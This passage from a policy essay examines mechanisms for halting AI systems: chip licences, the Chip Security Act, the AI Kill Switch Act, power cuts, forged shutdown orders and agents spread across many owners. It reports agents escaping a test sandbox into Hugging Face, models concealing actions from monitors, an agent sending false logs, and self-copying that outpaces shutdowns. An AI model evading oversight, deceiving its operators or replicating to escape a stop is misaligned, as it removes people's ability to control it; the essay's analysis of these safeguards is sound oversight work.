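Three of five looks best, but these figures are based on governments being more independent than they are. If one government asked two close allies to join it in refusing to sign, both might agree. One government would then be enough to stop everyone's chips, just as compromising one company was enough to steal Ronin's money.

National licensing lets a government act quickly against companies in its own country, but it can't restrain a government that wants to run a dangerous project itself. It also gives that government a great deal of power over domestic chip users. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest limiting abuse of this power by accepting a licence from any one of a group of major states, so that chips would stop only if every state in the group withheld a licence. This protects chip owners well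 but is very weak as an emergency shutdown mechanism, because any one of those governments could keep every chip running.

Aarne and Petrie treat changes to the rules on a chip separately from permission to keep using it. In their basic version, a group of major states must all sign any new set of rules, which might last three months. If they can't agree on a replacement, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the old rules. Without extensions, one state could threaten to let every chip lock down unless the others met its demands.

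The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are only three signers and an extension needs two, any two can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI research with global consequences should need every major state's consent. They think this would be more workable if it applied only to research chips, while chips serving the public kept running.

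Another safeguard is a minimum set of uses that no signer could withdraw. For example, a small group of chips might always work, as might models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A false stop would then interrupt research without shutting down every service that depends on AI. But Petrie and Aarne expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions, and mistakes in it would be hard to correct because no one could force owners to accept an update.

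### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected built-in off-switches in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, while members of the US Congress were proposing to require security features of that kind. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the company's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

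Reber argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It would create a single point of failure in chips used for medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and owners could not remove the switch. Reber compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia prefers optional software that customers control.

The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government access to them through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber argues that the government's access also made people trust it less.

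Supporters of chip licences had answered part of this argument before Nvidia made it. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. CNAS (2024) accepted in a later primer that built-in controls can be good or bad. Its good example is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that lets only legitimate operating software run on a device and helps deter theft. Its bad example is from the NSA. The flexHEG designers want anyone to be able to inspect the whole design. Petrie, writing the month after Nvidia's post, requires that nobody be able to use the security circuits to block legitimate work, extract data or alter results.

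These answers deal fairly well with secrecy. The Clipper comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Clipper's stored keys could expose people's messages, while a licensing key only lets a chip run. A thief who copied a licensing key could run chips without permission, which AI chips don't need today anyway, but could not stop any chips, because the real authority could still issue licences.

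The objection is much stronger for false stops, a new danger for the chip's owner that openness doesn't remove. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues themselves say that a licence required for general use is effectively a remote off-switch. An attacker who kept the authority offline for longer than the licences lasted could halt every chip that depended on it, and so could a government that decided to punish a foreign customer. Buyers outside the United States may find the second possibility more worrying.

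Nvidia's argument therefore applies most strongly to a single licensing body with short licences and one key for every chip. It also applies to a scheme in which all the signers must agree, although that looks like the most cautious form of shared control. With five such signers, blocking any one of them would stop every chip. Requiring three of five signatures reduces this risk, and accepting any one signature nearly removes it. But a foreign buyer would feel safest with its own government among the signers, and if any one signature were enough, that government could keep the chips running against Washington's wishes. A licence that the buyer fully trusts may therefore be useless for export control.

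Reber's medical and radar examples matter less for these designs, since CNAS proposes licences mainly for specialised data-centre chips. A hospital could still be affected if it rented computing power from a data centre whose licences had lapsed.

### Chips outside the scheme

Licences cannot stop chips that were built without a way to check for them. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older chips takes longer still. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But apart from any that had worn out, those chips would still provide as much computing power as they did when the scheme began. They would also become more useful as developers learned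 to train models with less computation.

Some existing chips might be able to join through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes using such an update to add a simpler form of licensing, and estimates that chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. Petrie's later paper acknowledges that this would be less secure than purpose-built circuits. Chips that have already been smuggled are the least likely to receive the update, because their owners have good reason to refuse it.

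Other chips would come from manufacturers that never joined. CNAS observed in 2024 that a small number of allied countries covered the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so few governments would need to cooperate. But China's Huawei also makes AI chips, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. A state that could make its own chips could gradually leave any flexHEG agreement by producing them without the extra processor. The designers expect licences to govern only the AI work that needs the most computation, and the licences would not cover models that people run on ordinary computers.

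The purpose-built hardware is not ready either. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) gave hardware-based controls its lowest readiness rating, which means that the technology has no working prototype. It gave its highest rating to data-centre controls, such as switching off the chips. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still listed chip licences as a proposal, although it noted that versions of the underlying technology exist.

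If a government can send inspectors to a data centre, it can already have the power there cut off. Licences would add the most control over data centres that inspectors can't reach, where the hardware enforcing the licences would also be most exposed to tampering.

### Chip security in Congress

American lawmakers are close to requiring a more modest control that would help locate chips but not shut them down. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. A draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, and location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The time the chip takes to reply shows the farthest it could be from the server.

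The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) explains that the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and that any one of the listed methods would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, but inspectors would need to arrive unannounced to catch someone moving chips. The rule would apply when chips are exported or change hands abroad, so it would not cover those already in a foreign data centre.

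The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. In December 2025 the company announced that it had developed technology able to meet some of the requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

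In July 2026, senators planned to add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but as of 4 December they had not done so and the final text had not appeared.

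None of the methods listed in the Chip Security Act requires a chip to stop working. But location checks could become a form of run permission if a later rule made chips lock themselves whenever they could not confirm they were in an approved place. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues warn that whoever ran the trusted servers could then shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. They suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers, so an operator could not single one out, and letting chips accept answers from servers in several countries.

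## Government shutdown orders across many operators

Chip licences would need new hardware, but a government could instead order companies to use their existing controls to stop AI systems. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow this. The bill mixes central and federated control, because one federal department would give the order and each company would carry it out on its own systems.

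The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The news drew attention to the bill, but it can't have inspired the wording, because the copy on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

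### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company is covered only if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

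Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on the system to an earlier version.

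The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
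- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that issued the alert after the Stryker attack, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of those two could veto the order, so although three offices would take part in the decision, it would effectively need only one approval.

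The concealment trigger requires no minimum level of harm, so a model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would satisfy it. A Secretary who wanted a pretext to halt a company's models could probably find one. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The department then has five days to reply, and failure to reply counts as a refusal, so a mistaken stop could easily last a week. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

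Companies that broke the rules would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be ruinous. But a company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a while. The department would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone, though it could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

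The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose stop mechanism failed, as OpenAI's did on 20 September, could avoid a fine by repairing it in that time. The grace period gives companies a reason to look for defects, but it seems too generous when the defect has kept a dangerous system running.

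### Research models and tests

A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the agents left the test when they left their sandbox. A company could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

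The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but the July agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's Control Room, by contrast, covers research and leaves out ChatGPT. A company could comply with the bill and still have no dependable way to stop its newest and least predictable models. The department might be able to close part of this gap when it revises the definitions each year, but it would be safer for Congress to do so in the bill itself.

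The bill's emphasis on building the capability in advance has some support. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, but for agents and physical harms it was mostly the technical means, without which a company can't carry out a shutdown order. Two language models classified the incidents, so I would treat the percentages as rough.

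### A government stop in June 2026

The government had already forced the withdrawal of two leading AI models without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

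The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a filter to block the method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The department has not published the order or stated its legal basis, so outsiders cannot judge whether this was a false stop.

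The order took effect quickly, but it affected far more people than it named because Anthropic had no narrower shutdown mechanism. The bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts would help, provided they know which accounts an order covers.

The bill requires a company to preserve the model's weights and records after a shutdown order, but it sets no conditions for resuming service. Perez found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contained binding requirements to stop a system, and that none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation could resume.

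A company would also have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department, whereas the entire intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two days. After an order, the company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied, with no fixed deadline. The 35-second halt at OpenAI covers only the last step of such a sequence. The scheme also fails open, in the sense that if the department were unreachable or undecided, no order would arrive and the models would keep running unless their owners stopped them.

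### Who holds each switch

A federal order can stop a system only if it reaches someone who controls part of it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the places where a system could be stopped into levels, from hardware and buildings to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control and may not be the system's developer.

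The levels also differ in how much unrelated activity they interrupt. A network company can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can switch off one chip or the whole site. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to work out where an incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Officials also need to know how to reach whoever controls it and how to check that it worked.

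A Brown University paper on cutting power to AI systems arranges similar measures as a ladder. The first three columns below follow Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, and the last applies the bill's definitions:

| Measure | Who carries it out | Why it might fail | Could an order under the bill require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The bill requires incident reports from covered companies |
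| Voluntary disconnection or withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about | Yes for access to a covered company's model, but not for accounts held elsewhere |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | Yes, if the developer is covered |
| Shutdown of the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Only if the operator is itself covered |
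| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | One missed connection is enough to defeat it | No |
| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines abroad | No |

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the bill would fail to stop a harmful agent. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends its owner false logs. The firm probably earns too little for the bill to cover it. The developer may be covered, but it controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines running it, so ordering the developer to stop the agent would achieve nothing.

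On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to accelerate independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. An executive order mainly directs a state's own agencies, so a lasting duty on companies would probably need legislation. In October, Perez found that state AI laws required reports, assessments or disclosures but gave no one the power to halt a running system.

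### Cutting the power

If every company in the chain refused or failed to act, officials could in principle cut off the electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could legally do so quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

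This is consistent with the high readiness rating that Barnett and his co-authors gave to data-centre controls, because switching off a data centre is technically easy if its operator cooperates. The Brown paper is about a moderately dangerous system on known hardware, where officials still feel bound by ordinary procedure. Colgan and colleagues expect that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened the whole country.

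Backup power would remain a problem even then. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of them, have readily switched to their own supply on several occasions.

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, part of a high-voltage line there came loose. Data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, the largest such transfer the regional grid operator PJM had experienced (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to switch. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in about nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

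In a similar event in July 2024, 60 data centres left the grid at once. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that they had switched themselves to backup supplies in response to a grid disturbance. Staff had to switch some systems back by hand, and the demand did not return for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once*.

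Neither event was a deliberate disconnection, and both were short. A substation fire in the same area in summer 2025 is a closer comparison. Data centres that depended on the substation ran on backup power for several days, according to state environmental officials cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

If a government orders the utility to cut power to a data centre, the data centre can switch to its backup generators, as it would in any other outage. Officials would also have to stop the generators or the fuel deliveries. The generators are on site, and an operator willing to turn them off could turn off the computers instead. Cutting the grid connection therefore adds little if the operator cooperates, and an uncooperative operator may be able to keep the system running for days.

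In the 2026 event, the grid coped with the unplanned loss of 3,800 megawatts, so a planned disconnection of one site would probably not endanger it for everyone else. Cutting off a whole cluster at once would be riskier because of the same rise in voltage.

### Impersonating an authorised party

If stopping one company, building or cable is not enough, one remedy is to give more people the power to stop a system. Perez proposes requiring a stop to be maintained at every site where an agent can be halted, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure. This would make it harder for a system to escape a stop, but it would also give an attacker more officials to impersonate and more companies to deceive, much as a stranger got an agent to shut itself down by copying its owner's name.

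Suppose one federal office can send shutdown orders to ten companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of obeying any forged order. An attacker who sends a forged order to all ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of causing at least one false shutdown. If three authorities can each send orders and the attacker impersonates each of them to every company, the 30 attempts raise that chance to 79%.

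These figures bear on a dispute in Congress about state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, which would stop states from adding stricter rules. There are good reasons for that position, but if many states also gained the power to order a shutdown, every company would need to recognise a genuine order from each of them, perhaps at night and within 90 minutes.

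A forged order would halt only the company that believed it, but someone who took control of the federal office's system could send authentic orders to every covered company. The bill partly defends against forgery by requiring a company to confirm to the department that it has carried out an order, so the department would learn of a forged order soon after the shutdown. A company could do better by calling the department back on a known number before shutting down a service that hospitals use, and could slow the service in the meantime.

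Forged permission to restart would be harder to catch because the bill has no restart procedure. A company that received a convincing message cancelling a shutdown order would have no rule to check it against. As with Control Room, a restart should need more than one person's approval, and the department should send the permission through a separate channel.

### The record of telephone interception

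Some critics think a compulsory switch would be worse than none. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), is an extreme version of that view. One reason for concern is that attackers might target a control point that every company has to build. Telephone interception provides some evidence, because governments have long required phone companies to build a way for police to listen to calls, in the United States under a 1994 law.

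From about August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used hidden software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to copy the calls of roughly 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, to prepaid mobile phones. The software used interception functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had those functions in its exchanges but had not bought the separate system for managing wiretaps, so it had no proper record of authorized wiretaps to compare with those actually running. The software was discovered after text messages began to fail.

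The Athens affair strongly supports the fear. The exchanges already had a function for copying calls, so the intruders did not have to invent one. The company had little reason to watch this function because it did not use it. A company could similarly neglect a stop mechanism that it builds to satisfy a regulator and hardly ever uses.

The evidence from Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, is more mixed. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that Chinese government hackers had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine breached companies.

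Information about wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its agents are under suspicion. But the hackers also took call records and other data that phone companies would hold without any interception law, so they would probably have attacked those companies anyway. The public record does not show that they got in through the wiretap systems. The episode is better evidence that compulsory access increases what intruders can take than that it attracts them.

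The comparison with AI shutdown holds in two respects: the law would require a particular capability, and many companies of uneven skill would have to guard it. Companies would also have to send incident reports to the department, whose central store of them would be another target. The bill exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests, but that would not keep out a hacker, who could learn from them which stop mechanisms had failed and how.

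Interception and shutdown are otherwise quite different. A wiretap is useful because nobody notices it, and the Greek intruders listened for months. A false stop cuts off customers' service, so the company notices at once and starts looking for the cause. It also gives the attacker no secrets. Most AI companies can already withdraw their own models, as Anthropic did in June, so a shutdown law adds less new access than a wiretap law did. The bill lets the government order companies to use their own shutdown controls but gives it no direct control over the models.

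That reassurance does not apply to an attacker who wants to prevent a stop. Like the Greek wiretaps, a quietly disabled shutdown mechanism causes no outage, and the company may not find out until it tries to use the mechanism. The remedy is regular drills. A company that halts some real jobs every month, without warning the staff who run them, would discover a disabled mechanism within weeks. The bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability and lets the department verify a stop after an order, but it does not expressly require such drills.

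### Systems with no common operator

All of these arrangements assume that somebody can find the machines running the system. Axios observes that strong AI systems already run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Shutting them down is manageable while one company controls all the computers, but becomes much harder when different people own them.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026) describes the duty as falling on developers of the most powerful AI systems. The bill's text applies to companies that operate a system and offer it through something like a hosted service. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may not fit that definition. Even if it did, the developer could stop its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

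Those copies would be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. If 20 owners each have a copy, and each has a 95% chance of complying with an order within a day, the chance that all 20 comply in that time is only 36%. An agent that can reinstall itself may need only one remaining copy to do so.

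Speed matters as much as coverage. If an agent's copies quadruple between one round of shutdowns and the next, the authorities must halt more than three-quarters of them each time to make progress. Starting with 100 copies, halting 80 leaves 20, which grow to 80 by the next round, while halting 70 leaves 30, which grow to 120. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

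A decentralised network would add owners in countries that do not recognise the order, and volunteers who may not know what their machines are running. An American order could apply to owners under American jurisdiction, but other governments would have to deal with the rest. If one government refused, its country could become a refuge for the system. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand on whom to call and what evidence to accept.

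The remaining options are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options for countering an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight it. Shutting down the internet would also cut off many of the people trying to coordinate the response, and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy equipment that hospitals and water systems need.

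It is far better to act while one company still holds every copy. The bill partly recognises this by treating a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident even if nobody has been harmed, when the company may still be able to stop the system completely. But the bill would give the company 15 days to report the incident, and an agent with access to its weights and the internet could copy itself elsewhere within hours.
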